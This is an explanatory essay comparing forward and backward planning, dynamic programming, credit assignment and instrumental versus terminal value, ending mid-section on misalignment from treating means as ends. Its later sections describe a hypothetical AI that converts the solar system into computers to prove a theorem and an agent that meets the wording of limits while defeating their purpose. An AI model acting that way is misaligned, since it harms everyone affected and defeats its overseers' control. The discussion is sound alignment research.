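The GRT planner combines the two directions. It first works backward to estimate how far each fact is from the goal, then searches forward using those estimates. Adding up the distances of separate facts can count the same steps more than once. In one three-block problem, the distances of all the facts in the starting state add up to 8, although the goal is only three moves away. GRT groups facts that the same steps produce and gets the correct answer, 3. Because it calculates backward, it needs special methods to complete goals that describe only part of a state.

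Forward search stayed competitive. LAMA, another forward planner that uses such estimates, won the 2011 International Planning Competition's track for finding good plans without having to prove them optimal.

### Suda's mirror image

Suda proves that forward search is not inherently easier than backward search for STRIPS problems, despite the success of forward planners. Any such problem has a *dual*, a transformed problem in which forward search performs the same steps as backward search on the original. Suda credits earlier versions of the result to Massey in 1999 and Pettersson in 2005.

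To construct the dual, the designer makes two changes:

- Each action swaps its preconditions with the facts it deletes.
- The new starting state contains every fact that is not in the old goal, and the new goal contains every fact that was not true in the old starting state.

The errand has seven facts, and the dual starts with all of them true except "neighbour has medicine". In the dual, taking the medicine next door requires "medicine in hand" and "at pharmacy", the two facts it deletes in the original problem. It adds "neighbour has medicine" and deletes "medicine in hand", which was its precondition in the original. Every fact is then true except "medicine in hand", which is the next subgoal in the original search. A fact is true in the dual when the original plan doesn't currently require it.

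The same relationship holds at every step. If t is the subgoal in the original problem and X is the set of all facts, the matching state in the dual is X \ t. An action deletes nothing in t exactly when all the facts it deletes are in X \ t, so the regression rule allows the action exactly when the dual action's preconditions hold. The results also match:

X \ ((t \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)) = ((X \ t) ∪ add(a)) \ pre(a)

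The left side is everything outside the new subgoal, and the right side is what the dual action produces. The proof depends on subgoals being simple lists of facts that must be true, so it doesn't carry over directly to planning languages that allow negative conditions such as "the door is not locked".

Suda then tested how hard these duals are in practice by giving three planners 180 seconds for each of 1,564 problems from planning competitions and for each problem's dual. FF solved 1,009 of the originals but only 136 of the duals. LAMA solved 1,192 originals and 175 duals, and Mp, which turns planning into a logic problem, solved 1,114 originals and 329 duals.

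Much of FF's loss came from unreachable subgoals. When Suda made FF ignore actions that add nothing new, it solved 204 duals. When he also made it discard states containing certain impossible combinations, such as those that put an agent in two places at once in the original problems, it solved 682. Replacing FF's usual opening strategy with a more systematic search raised the total to 695.

Even then, FF solved fewer duals than originals, but the dual worked better for some kinds of problem. Of 50 woodworking problems, the improved planner solved 44 through their duals, while ordinary FF solved 18 of the originals. Of 30 floor-tiling problems, they solved 17 and 7. Suda thinks FF did badly on the floor-tiling problems partly because of how it divided the goal into subgoals, so poor subgoals can hinder a forward planner too.

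Suda concludes that differences in performance come from the problems, not the search direction. That seems right for STRIPS, but competition problems consistently favor forward planners. They usually specify the whole starting state and only part of the goal, so a forward planner has more information to work with.

### Language models planning backward

*Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, November 2024) tested whether language models also find one direction easier. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so the figures are primarily of historical interest.

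The researchers gave the model three kinds of problem. In the first, it had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 10 or 12 points. In the second, it had to turn one list of numbers into another using operations such as reversing the list. The third was Blocksworld, in which it had to rearrange four coloured blocks. For each problem, the model generated up to six candidate plans, checked them itself and submitted one. They ran 200 trials for each setting.

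The model usually did better in the direction where a standard search algorithm needed fewer steps. Bottlenecks explain much of this difference. If a bedroom is at the end of a long hallway, a planner starting from the bedroom has only one way to go, while one starting elsewhere in the house has many.

But the model was also worse at planning backward in general. Ren and colleagues suspected that this was due to biases in the training data and to the way language models generate text from beginning to end. They therefore had the model "flip" the problem by swapping the start and the goal, plan forward from the original goal, and then reverse the resulting plan. The table shows success rates for four of the ten settings.

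| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Mix of forward and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way network, 12 points | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| One-way network, 12 points | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Number lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocksworld | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Backward and flipped planning search the same paths in the same direction, so the difference in their results comes from how the model handled the task. In the one-way network, flipping more than doubled the success rate. Mixing forward and flipped attempts worked best in all four settings, partly because it gave the model more varied candidates to check.

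In Blocksworld, though, flipping did worse than ordinary forward planning. The problems specified the whole starting arrangement but sometimes only part of the goal, such as "red on orange". When the model flipped such a problem, it had to make up the rest of the new starting state. Suda's planners also had to handle complete starting states and partial goals. Flipping also requires reversible actions, and in one-way networks the model sometimes made mistakes when it reversed the connections.

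GPT-4o could sometimes tell which direction was easier. It chose correctly in 78.5% of the two-way networks but in only 60.5% of the one-way networks.

Later work has tried to make backward reasoning more reliable. *BAR* (2025) describes a language-model agent that plans backward for complex tasks in Minecraft, where the starting state may be very different from the goal. Planning only backward can fail to account for what the agent already has, so the system also tracks the agent's state and resolves conflicts as it plans.

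Ren and colleagues had suggested training models on correct examples of backward reasoning. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model built to reason backward and choose a direction according to the type of problem. The model did better than forward-only models on several sets of mathematics problems and gave shorter answers. This suggests the weakness Ren and colleagues found isn't permanent, although solving mathematics problems is different from planning actions.

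### A network that appears to search from both ends

The language models in Ren's study were told which way to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that learned to play Sokoban without such instructions. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible.

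The network learned from rewards and had no built-in model for predicting what its moves would do, so it might have been repeating moves that worked before rather than planning. To find out, Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect particular information in a network's internal activity. The probes could predict which squares the player would step on later and which way it would push each box. The probes' predictions became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

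When the researchers displayed these predictions on the grid, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network appeared to replace a blocked route with a longer one. Growing routes from both ends resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. With three choices at every step, two searches that each run 10 steps before meeting cover about 118,000 sequences in total, compared with 3.5 billion for a single search 20 steps deep.

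Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to make it take a longer route than it normally would. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of tests of the player's own route, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes. For box routes, it worked in 56% to 81% of tests, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

These experiments give good evidence that the network's internal plans affect what it does. The evidence that the network builds these plans from both ends is weaker, because it comes from example routes that the researchers inspected by eye.

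### When people predict backward

People also seem to switch between reasoning forward and backward to suit the problem. *Why people predict backward or forward*, a summary of a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, begins with a paper maze that has many dead ends but only one route to the exit. Tracing back from the exit avoids the dead ends that someone starting at the entrance will run into.

The researchers distinguish *divergent* problems, which have more possible future states than past ones, from *convergent* problems, which have more possible past states than future ones. In their model, backward prediction requires less work in divergent problems, and forward prediction requires less in convergent ones.

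The researchers tested this in six studies. Participants learned which emojis tended to lead to which others, then chose actions to reach the ones that carried large rewards. They received no feedback on these choices, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Participants used backward prediction in divergent tasks and switched to forward prediction in convergent ones. They did the same when reaching the reward took two actions.

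The researchers could tell the strategies apart because the form of backward prediction they studied is biased toward emojis that often come before the reward, even when others lead to it more reliably. In an invented example, emoji A leads to the reward 50% of the time and emoji B 90% of the time, but participants start at A in nine rounds out of ten. Someone predicting forward will choose B. Someone who asks which emoji usually came before the reward will choose A, because it came first in about 83% of the rewarded rounds.

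A regression planner in a classical problem doesn't make this mistake, because it works from the effects of actions, not from how often they have occurred. The researchers say that future models of backward prediction could correct for the bias.

### Which problems suit which direction

Backward search works best when few actions lead into the goal and many lead out of the start, as in a maze with one route to the exit or a house with a bedroom at the end of a hallway. Ren and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs are often like this too, because the last steps of a proof are closely related to the statement being proved, while there are many ways to begin.

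Forward search works best when there are few choices at the start and many ways to arrive at the goal. It also has an advantage when the problem fully describes the start but only partly describes the goal, or when many combinations of facts are impossible. In such problems, a backward planner may spend much of its time on subgoals that no plan can reach, even if few actions lead directly to the goal.

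Searching from both ends can help when each end has many branches but the planner can recognise where the two searches meet. The meeting point is easier to recognise when the goal is a complete state, as in finding a path between two points. When the goal leaves some facts unspecified, the planner has to check whether a state from the forward search satisfies a subgoal from the backward search.

If the only goal in the errand is for the neighbour to have the medicine, backward search is more efficient. It generates four subgoals, while a forward search that extends the oldest path first generates all six states. The two extra states belong to the clinic trip.

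## Passing value backward, and when it agrees with forward search

*Dynamic programming*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, usually works backward from the end of a problem, passing back numbers. It gives each state a *value*, the most an agent can still gain from that state. A regression planner also works backward, starting from G in the medicine errand, but it never calculates what the clinic trip is worth.

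### The Bellman equation

When every action has one certain result, the Bellman equation for a problem like the errand is:

V(s) = max{ w(s), max over a of [V(s′) - c(s, a)] }

Here s is a state, V(s) is its value, and w(s) is the worth of ending there. Each action a possible in s has a cost c(s, a) and leads to a state s′. The agent can either halt and receive w(s), or take an action at its cost and continue from s′. LaValle treats halting as a special action that costs nothing and changes nothing, which lets the same equation cover plans of any length.

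The value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it, so the calculation begins at the states where no further action is possible. The calculation below ignores the rule against breaking in.

| State | If the agent halts | If the agent continues | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | no action possible | 10 |
| H | 4 | no action possible | 4 |
| M | 0 | take the medicine next door: 10 - 1 = 9 | 9 |
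| P | 0 | break in: 9 - 1 = 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | bring back the remedy: 4 - 1 = 3 | 3 |
| S | 0 | pharmacy: 8 - 1 = 7; clinic: 3 - 2 = 1 | 7 |

The agent uses the table by picking the option that produced the value of its current state. From home it goes to the pharmacy, breaks in and delivers the medicine. The value of M leaves out the 2 the agent has already lost, because nothing it does at M can change that. The 9 is also a forecast, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reward for holding the medicine.

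### Amounts instead of conditions

Passing value backward brings both the 10 at G and the 4 at H to S, where the agent can compare what remains of them. Regression passes back only the conditions for reaching one goal. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain the difference by treating a goal as a very coarse value function, positive for states that satisfy the goal and zero for the rest. Each regression step then finds the states from which one particular sequence of actions reaches the goal. Other states might still reach the goal by a different sequence. If the planner regresses through every possible action at each step and combines the results, it finds all the states that can reach the goal in that number of steps.

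Even then, the planner has identified only which states can reach the goal. For G, the combined region contains S, P, M and G. The clinic is outside it, although an agent there can still gain 3.

A planner can also assign values to conditions. Boutilier and colleagues describe methods that group states with the same value and regress a description of each group. In the errand, the planner could give "medicine in hand" the value 9 without listing every state in which the agent has the medicine. This saves a lot of work when most facts about a state don't affect its value.

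### Why the best path is also the best series of steps

The value table leads to S-P-M-G, the path that forward search chose by comparing all six paths as wholes. This agreement holds whenever the value of a path is the sum of what its steps contribute. To see why, take a path of two actions. Let r(s, a) be what an action adds to the total, which is negative if the action only costs something. A planner that compares whole paths looks for:

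max over a₁ and a₂ of [r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + w(s₃)]

The proof rewrites this as a choice made one step at a time:

1. To find the best pair of actions, the planner can find the best second action for each first action, then compare the first actions. The single maximum becomes two, one inside the other: max over a₁ of { max over a₂ of [r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + w(s₃)] }.
2. The first reward, r(s₁, a₁), is the same whichever second action the agent takes. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best, so the reward can move outside the inner maximum: max over a₁ of { r(s₁, a₁) + max over a₂ of [r(s₂, a₂) + w(s₃)] }.
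3. The inner maximum is now the most the agent can gain from s₂ onward, which is V(s₂). The expression becomes max over a₁ of { r(s₁, a₁) + V(s₂) }, the step-by-step choice in the Bellman equation.
4. For a path of three actions, the last two form a two-action problem that steps 1 to 3 have already solved. The same argument then adds one more action at the front, and so on for any length.

LaValle gives the same derivation with costs and minima, and sums up the idea by saying that portions of optimal plans are themselves optimal. If the agent could replace the end of its plan with something better, the original plan wouldn't have been optimal.

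Written out for the errand, the values of the six paths and the nested choices give the same number:

max{0, -1, -2, 7, -2, 1} = max{0, -1 + max[0, -1 + max(0, -1 + 10)], -2 + max(0, -1 + 4)} = 7

If several paths tie for the best value, the two methods may choose different ones. A best path must also exist. If the agent can gain value each time it goes around a loop, another lap will always improve the plan.

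The proof doesn't require the planner to work backward. Lavalle also describes a forward version of dynamic programming, which calculates the lowest cost of reaching each state from the start. In the errand, these costs are 0 for S, 1 for P, 2 for M and C, and 3 for G and H. Subtracting them from the worth of the final states gives 7 for G and 1 for H, so the planner again chooses the break-in route. The forward version finds the best way to every state from one start. The backward version finds the best action from every state, so its table already shows what to do next if someone drops the agent off at the clinic.

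### How much work each method takes

Three actions allow about 3.5 billion different sequences over 20 steps. Suppose these sequences pass through only 1,000 different states. Dynamic programming then evaluates three actions in each of 1,000 states for each of 20 steps, or 60,000 evaluations in total. In general, with A actions, N states and K steps, there are A^K sequences, and dynamic programming makes K × N × A evaluations.

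Dynamic programming saves computation when paths meet. Millions of sequences may pass through the same state, but it works out how best to continue from that state only once for each number of remaining steps. A forward planner can make a similar saving with multiple-path pruning. It can also combine the two directions by growing a tree of possibilities from the present state and then passing values back from the ends of the branches to the root. Boutilier and colleagues describe this "rollback" as a form of dynamic programming limited to states the agent can reach.

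In the errand there is nothing to save, because only one path leads to each state. Both methods evaluate five actions.

Dynamic programming can also be the slower method. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts allow about a billion. With three actions and 20 steps, dynamic programming then needs about 64 billion evaluations, more than 18 times the number of action sequences. Many of these states may be impossible to reach from the start or irrelevant to the goal. Boutilier and colleagues give this wasted work as a reason AI planning researchers made little use of dynamic programming.

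### Where the proof breaks down

The third step of the proof gives each state a single value, however the agent got there. This works only under the *Markov assumption* that the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

Suppose taking the bus to the clinic subtracts 2 from a plan's value, and walking there through the rain subtracts 1. If the agent arrives soaked, the remedy gets wet on the way back and is worth only 1. A planner that records only "at the clinic" and assumes the agent is dry values that state at 3, so walking appears to be worth 2 and taking the bus 1. But the complete walking trip is worth -1, because travel subtracts 2 and the wet remedy adds only 1.

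The designer can fix this by splitting the clinic into two states, one for a dry agent and one for a wet agent. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the Markov assumption applies to the model, not to the world, so adding the missing facts to the state can restore it, though the model then has more states. A rule about how the agent obtained the medicine would also require the state to include some history.

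The second step of the proof fails if the value of a path isn't a sum. Suppose an employer judges a courier by her average earnings per trip. Her first trip earns 1, and she can then make either one more trip that earns 4 or two more that earn a total of 7. Judged from after the first trip, the single trip is better because it averages 4 rather than 3.5. Over the whole day, though, making two more trips is better because it averages about 2.67 rather than 2.5. The best plan for the day therefore ends with a part that isn't the best when judged alone. The courier could solve this by keeping track of her earnings and number of trips, and calculating the average only at the end.

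The two methods must also use the same model of the world to agree. Suppose the pharmacy has installed a steel shutter that raises the cost of breaking in from 1 to 8. A forward planner whose model includes the shutter values the break-in route at 0 and chooses the clinic, worth 1. A planner using the old value table still assigns the pharmacy a value of 7 and goes there.

Finally, both methods must count the same outcomes. Suppose both planners know about the shutter, but the backward planner starts only from G and gives the weaker remedy no value. It finds nothing better than staying home, while the forward planner chooses the clinic. The two planners agree once the backward planner also counts the 4 at H. The agent must also rank the outcomes the same way throughout, and an agent whose preferences change may not.

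### Why chance calls for policies

If actions have uncertain results, the value of an action must average over the states it might lead to:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The equation now describes a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for each state the agent might reach. A fixed sequence of actions can perform much worse than a policy.

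For example, an agent faces two closed doors, one of which hides a prize worth 10. Before opening a door, it sees a coin land. Heads means the prize is on the left, and tails means it is on the right. A fixed sequence of actions, such as "watch the coin, then open the left door", finds the prize half the time and earns 5 on average, whichever door it opens. The policy "open the left door after heads and the right door after tails" earns 10 every time.

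The difference comes from the order of choosing and averaging. A planner that compares fixed sequences averages over the coin before it chooses the best door:

max over doors of [½ × 10 + ½ × 0] = 5

A planner that compares policies chooses the best door for each result before it averages:

½ × max(10, 0) + ½ × max(0, 10) = 10

Forward search and dynamic programming agree again if the forward planner also compares policies. It can do this with a tree that branches for each action and each possible result.

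Replanning after every step doesn't always help an agent that compares fixed sequences. If the game costs 7 to play, the agent expects to lose 2 and stays out, so it never sees the coin or gets the chance to replan. The policy would have made a profit of 3.

The policy is better only because the agent can see the coin. If it can't, it earns 5 on average whatever it does. Classical planners can use fixed sequences because they know the starting state and the result of every action, so observations during the plan would tell the agent nothing new. Boutilier and colleagues explain that when the agent can see only part of the situation, the planner can treat the agent's probabilities for the possible states as a state. But there are infinitely many combinations of probabilities, which makes these problems far harder to solve.

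The best policy may also depend on how much time is left. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot can fetch and deliver either coffee or mail. The coffee is worth more, but each attempt to deliver it succeeds only 30% of the time, while mail delivery always succeeds. With two actions left, the robot should start with the mail, for an expected value of 1 compared with 0.9 for the coffee. With three actions left, it should start with the coffee, because it has time for a second delivery attempt, which raises the expected value to 2.43, compared with 2 for the mail.

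The requirement that values add up is also stricter when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose someone needs 10 by the evening to pay the rent and has no use for more. A morning job pays either 8 or 2, with equal probability. In the afternoon there is a safe job that pays 3 and a risky one that pays either 8 or nothing, also with equal probability. The risky job pays more on average, but someone who earned 8 in the morning should take the safe one. Someone who earned 2 should take the risky one, because the safe job can't cover the rent. This policy covers the rent 75% of the time, while always taking the same afternoon job covers it only half the time. To find this policy by dynamic programming, the planner has to include the money earned so far in the state.

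Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify exactly which measures of the total reward dynamic programming can optimize. They also find that passing back the probabilities of all possible totals, instead of only an average, adds no measures to that list.

The time frame matters too. Many problems have no fixed end, so planners often use *discounting*, which gives less weight to later rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) examines methods that pass back full distributions of returns. Some of the utility functions it considers work both with a fixed end and with discounting over an unlimited future. Others work only with a fixed end, and at least one of these also requires no discounting.

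### Learning which earlier states deserve credit

All of these calculations require the planner to have a model of the world already. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error and may have to build its own model. When a reward arrives after many actions, the agent has to work out which earlier states and actions helped to produce it, a problem called *credit assignment*.

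A common method adjusts the estimated value of a state after each move:

v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) - v(s)]

Here v(s) is the current estimate, r is the reward for the move and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. When the agent first delivers the medicine, this update raises the value of M but leaves the values of P and S unchanged. The agent can pass the increase back to earlier states by simulating moves with its model.

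With a *forward model*, the agent picks a state, predicts what would follow and updates the state it picked, so it needs some way to tell that P is now worth revisiting. With a *backward model*, the agent starts from M, predicts which states could have come before it and updates those, so it reaches P directly.

Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, tested when forward and backward models each work better, using artificial chains of states. In three-layer chains, the backward model gave more accurate values when many states led into a few (500 into 50 into 5), and the forward model did better when a few states led into many (5 into 50 into 500). When they varied the proportions in two-layer chains, the advantage shifted gradually from one model to the other.

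Having many routes into the goal can help when passing value backward, although it is usually a reason to avoid searching backward. A searcher needs only one route, so each extra predecessor is another possibility to check, whereas an agent assigning credit needs good values for all the predecessors. A backward model can update many of them after a single discovery. When each state has few possible successors, those updates are also less likely to depend on an unusual result.

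A mistake in a backward model can do less harm than one in a forward model. A faulty forward model might predict that going to the clinic puts the medicine in the agent's hand, which would inflate the value of a real choice. A faulty backward model might predict that the agent could have taken the medicine from a cellar under the pharmacy. If the cellar doesn't exist, the update raises a value that the agent will never act on. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for using backward models while they are still inaccurate, and adds that an accurate one should perform like a good forward model. Backward models' mistakes can still affect real choices, because a model can also output a real state that doesn't lead to the reward, and because in a neural network, changing the value of an imaginary state can affect the values of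 similar real ones.

Chelu and colleagues also compared forward and backward models in a small navigation task. Random movements did less harm with the backward model, and when rewards were random, the agent learned good behaviour faster with it. When rewards were extremely random, even the backward model couldn't represent the task accurately.

Backward models have a disadvantage of their own, which is that they depend on how the agent behaves. In the long run, the probability that the agent came from state s by action a, given that it is now in s′, is:

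P(s, a | s′) = d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) / d(s′)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses a there. Suppose the agent usually buys the medicine at the pharmacy's night hatch. The backward model will predict that an agent holding the medicine probably bought it. If the agent starts breaking in instead, that prediction becomes wrong even though the pharmacy hasn't changed. A forward model would still be correct, because breaking in and buying have the same results as before. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the backward model's dependence on the agent's behaviour a crucial disadvantage, especially while the agent is still improving that behaviour.

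### Later work on backward models

Some researchers have looked for the benefits of a backward model without learning an explicit model of how the world changes. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) uses *eligibility traces*, which record how much credit earlier states should receive when something new happens. The method learns the average trace for each state and can skip unimportant states. The effect is similar to planning backward in large jumps.

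Backward models can also suggest new behaviour. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method called recall traces, in which an agent imagines sequences of moves that end in a given state, puts them in forward order and learns to imitate them. It can therefore learn from actions it has never taken. The survey also cites evidence that backward models generalise better than forward ones when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience.

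*Looking Backward* (2024) is more cautious about methods of this kind. It says earlier work on returning to high-value states didn't solve the problem of goals that rarely produce a reward. Another method didn't need rewards, but it relied heavily on the quality of its backward model, and its developers had tested it only in fairly simple mazes. Bush and colleagues note that planning backward remains much less common than planning forward in modern reinforcement learning.

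Two recent papers use backward prediction to train forward models. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a system for controlling robots, learns to predict the previous state as well as the next one. Predicting backward shapes how the system represents each state during training, and after training the robot uses only the forward model.

*Two Actions from One State* (2026) trains a network to reconstruct the previous state from the current state and the last action. This discourages the network from mapping two different previous states to the same current state after the same action, because it couldn't then reconstruct both. If its reconstruction errors are always smaller than ε, two previous states that differ by more than 2ε can't lead to the same current state after the same action. The training therefore helps the state keep information about the past, which a planner needs if its values are to depend on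 the state alone.

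## What instrumental value is and how it misleads

The value table for the errand gives "medicine in hand" a value of 9, although holding the medicine helps nobody by itself. The 9 is *instrumental value*, the worth something has because of what the agent expects it to lead to. The 10 for the neighbour having the medicine is *terminal value*, the worth an agent gives to something apart from what it leads to. A planner can store both as plain numbers, and confusing them causes several kinds of mistake.

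### Subgoals that inherit their worth

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a design for AI systems that would reliably benefit people. In his design, only the top goal is desirable in itself. Every other goal inherits its desirability from a parent goal that the agent predicts it will lead to.

In his worked example, an agent rates event A at 23.75 and the absence of A at 8.94, so bringing about A is worth the difference, 14.81. If another event, E, has an 83% chance of leading to A, E is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If the agent later lowers its rating of A to 19, the value of bringing about A falls to 10.06 and that of E to 8.35.

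The errand works the same way. Going to the pharmacy leads to a total of 7 and the best alternative, going to the clinic, leads to 1, so getting to the pharmacy is worth 6 more than not getting there. If the agent doesn't know the way, and a map gives it a 50% chance of finding the pharmacy, looking at the map is worth 3, provided the agent can still go to the clinic if it doesn't find the pharmacy.

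Desirability usually passes along a whole chain, but Yudkowsky points out that it doesn't always. Suppose a night bus takes people to the pharmacy, and going to the pharmacy normally gets people their medicine. The pharmacy is closed when the bus arrives, so taking the night bus is useless even though being at the pharmacy is generally useful. The chain fails because "being at the pharmacy" covers many cases, and what is true of most of them isn't true of arriving on the night bus.

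Yudkowsky also argues that an agent with enough computing power could do without subgoals and judge each action separately by how well it expects the action to serve the top goal. In a mailing-list message from the same month, *Re: ethics is knowable*, he called subgoals "way stations" that save computing power but make the agent's thinking more complicated. An agent that compares the six complete paths of the errand is a small example of planning without subgoals. It finds the break-in route without giving a value to being at the pharmacy.

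Few problems are small enough to search completely. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched by brute force without dividing the game into subgoals. It still couldn't follow every line of play to the end, so it had to score positions by counting pieces and checking for strategic advantages, even though pieces matter in chess only for their effect on the result.

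### When the link to the goal fails

Yudkowsky took the idea further in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences. He describes a simple decision system where actions lead straight to outcomes with certain probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. This system contains no instrumental values. They appear only when the designer adds the events between an action and its outcome, and some intermediate state B tends to lead to an outcome C however the agent reaches B. The agent can then plan backward from C through B. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as only an aid to computing plans, which an agent should discard wherever this regularity is missing.

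Sometimes B stops leading to C. For example, someone about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. Driving there, getting into the car and carrying the car keys no longer have instrumental value. At other times B still leads to C in general, but not if the agent reaches B in a particular way. The shopper needs to get into the car, but if they do it by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, the car may no longer get them to the supermarket.

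Both failures can happen on the errand. An agent that smashes the medicine bottle while grabbing it may still count as having the medicine in hand, but the stored value of 9 no longer applies. The pharmacy is worth visiting only while the agent has a usable way to continue from there.

| Situation | Value of being at the pharmacy | Value of going there from home | Best choice from home |
|---|---|---|---|
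| The agent can use the break-in | 8 | 7 | Break in and deliver the medicine |
| The break-in is ruled out, but the night hatch is open | 6 | 5 | Buy and deliver the medicine |
| The break-in is ruled out and there is no hatch | 0 | -1 | Clinic trip |
| The neighbour has already recovered | 0 | -1 | Stay home |

Whichever way it searches, an agent that keeps the stored 8 after someone rules out the break-in will end up stranded at the pharmacy.

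Instrumental values also depend on what the agent believes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wants to give their sister penicillin to cure her pneumonia. If they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would want to keep it away from her, even though they would still want her to live just as much.

Dropping a stored value too readily has its own risks. In 2001, Yudkowsky discussed people who always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even when they see no need to. A direct calculation might show that the half hour is wasted, but it leaves out problems the traveller hasn't thought of, such as a twisted ankle. Missing the flight would also be much worse than waiting at the gate. The habit is still instrumental, since it only matters for catching flights. But it helps over many trips, so the fact that it looks pointless on one trip is a weak reason to abandon it.

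Other shortcuts depend on a specific link. For these, Yudkowsky suggested that the system record where each one came from, so that it could cancel the shortcut as soon as the goal behind it no longer applied. In the errand example, the planner would record that the pharmacy's value of 8 depends on the break-in, so ruling out the break-in would also remove that value.

### The limits a subgoal carries

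An agent that remembers why it wants something has a reason to be careful about how it gets it. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, the AI alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) suggest that this could help make AI systems safer.

They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. If there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, getting some becomes a subgoal. Now it matters that the oven keeps working and that nobody breaks the eggs, because the cake still needs both. The subgoal therefore has implicit limits, since pursuing it must not spoil the other subgoals.

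The limits are broader when the agent doesn't know what it will need next. A chef who cares only about a restaurant's success can't predict tomorrow's orders, so the chef should avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that a future dish might need. Other chefs are working toward the same end, so the chef should put leftover eggs back where the others can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every task. A chef whose terminal goal was one cake might grab them all, but a chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake would keep them available to everyone.

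Wentworth and Lorell suggest that it might be possible to build an AI that has only goals of this kind and no terminal goal. It would avoid interfering with the things that most agents need for most purposes and would make its behaviour predictable to others. They think this would give it much of what researchers call *corrigibility*, roughly a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

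An implicit limit could rule out the break-in on the errand. Suppose the agent will need the same pharmacy next week for a purchase with a net value of 8, and a break-in would get it banned. Breaking in is worth 7, while the clinic trip followed by next week's purchase is worth 9. But if the purchase were worth only 4, the clinic trip and purchase would total 5, and the agent would break in. The limit depends on the agent's other plans, so it can't replace a rule that holds whatever the break-in would achieve.

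One critic in the discussion of the post argued that such limits are usually either too strict to let the agent function or too easy to evade. Most actions have side effects that make something harder for someone, so strict limits could paralyse the agent. A clever agent could satisfy the wording of looser limits while defeating their purpose. For example, the critic saw no way to turn "keep your actions reversible" into a constraint that allows normal behaviour and prevents such evasion. A corrigible agent can avoid paralysis by asking the person it works for when it's unsure, but an agent with no terminal goal might not work for anyone.

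Another commenter proposed replacing fixed limits with prices. The agent would set a price on using eggs, occupying a counter or making noise, and go ahead when the result was worth the total. One of the authors replied that they hadn't expected hard limits either and had used them to illustrate the idea. The first critic thought the suggestion was mostly right but doubted that an agent could price everything, since damage to its reputation, for instance, depends on how a whole society reacts.

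The agent could also check each planned action against its final goal. That requires having a final goal, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly when the agent pursues several subgoals at once. But Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives a reason to think the extra work is small. In a long chain of subgoals, work on the 25th must already avoid damaging the ones above it, so one more goal at the top adds little work. Most of the effort goes into problems such as how to build a factory.

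The limits also protect only what the agent's own side needs. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city, but hope that respecting widely useful resources would protect outsiders too. Commenters doubted this. A chef who takes care of the kitchen doesn't make it a good home for cockroaches, and in policing and war the aim is often to stop someone else from reaching their goal. Even within the restaurant, the head chef may close the kitchen for renovation, which stops everyone else's work.

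Wentworth and Lorell's basic observation seems right, because an agent that ruins its other subgoals is planning badly by its own standards. Their proposal to remove the terminal goal is harder to defend, because in the cake and restaurant examples that goal determines which limits matter and when breaking one is worthwhile. Without it, the proposal depends on most goals sharing the same limits.

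### Rewarding the means

The opposite mistake is to give a subgoal value of its own. In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI that someone asks to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. He thought this could happen if the designers made something they wanted only as a means into the AI's top goal. They wanted a proof for people to read, but the AI would not understand that context.

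Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight mixture of means and ends can be disastrous. Their paper, which also appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, considers an agent that learns from a reward function of this form:

r̂ = (1 - β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward for being in a state, V is the state's value if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on, and β is the share of value in the mixture. Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best.

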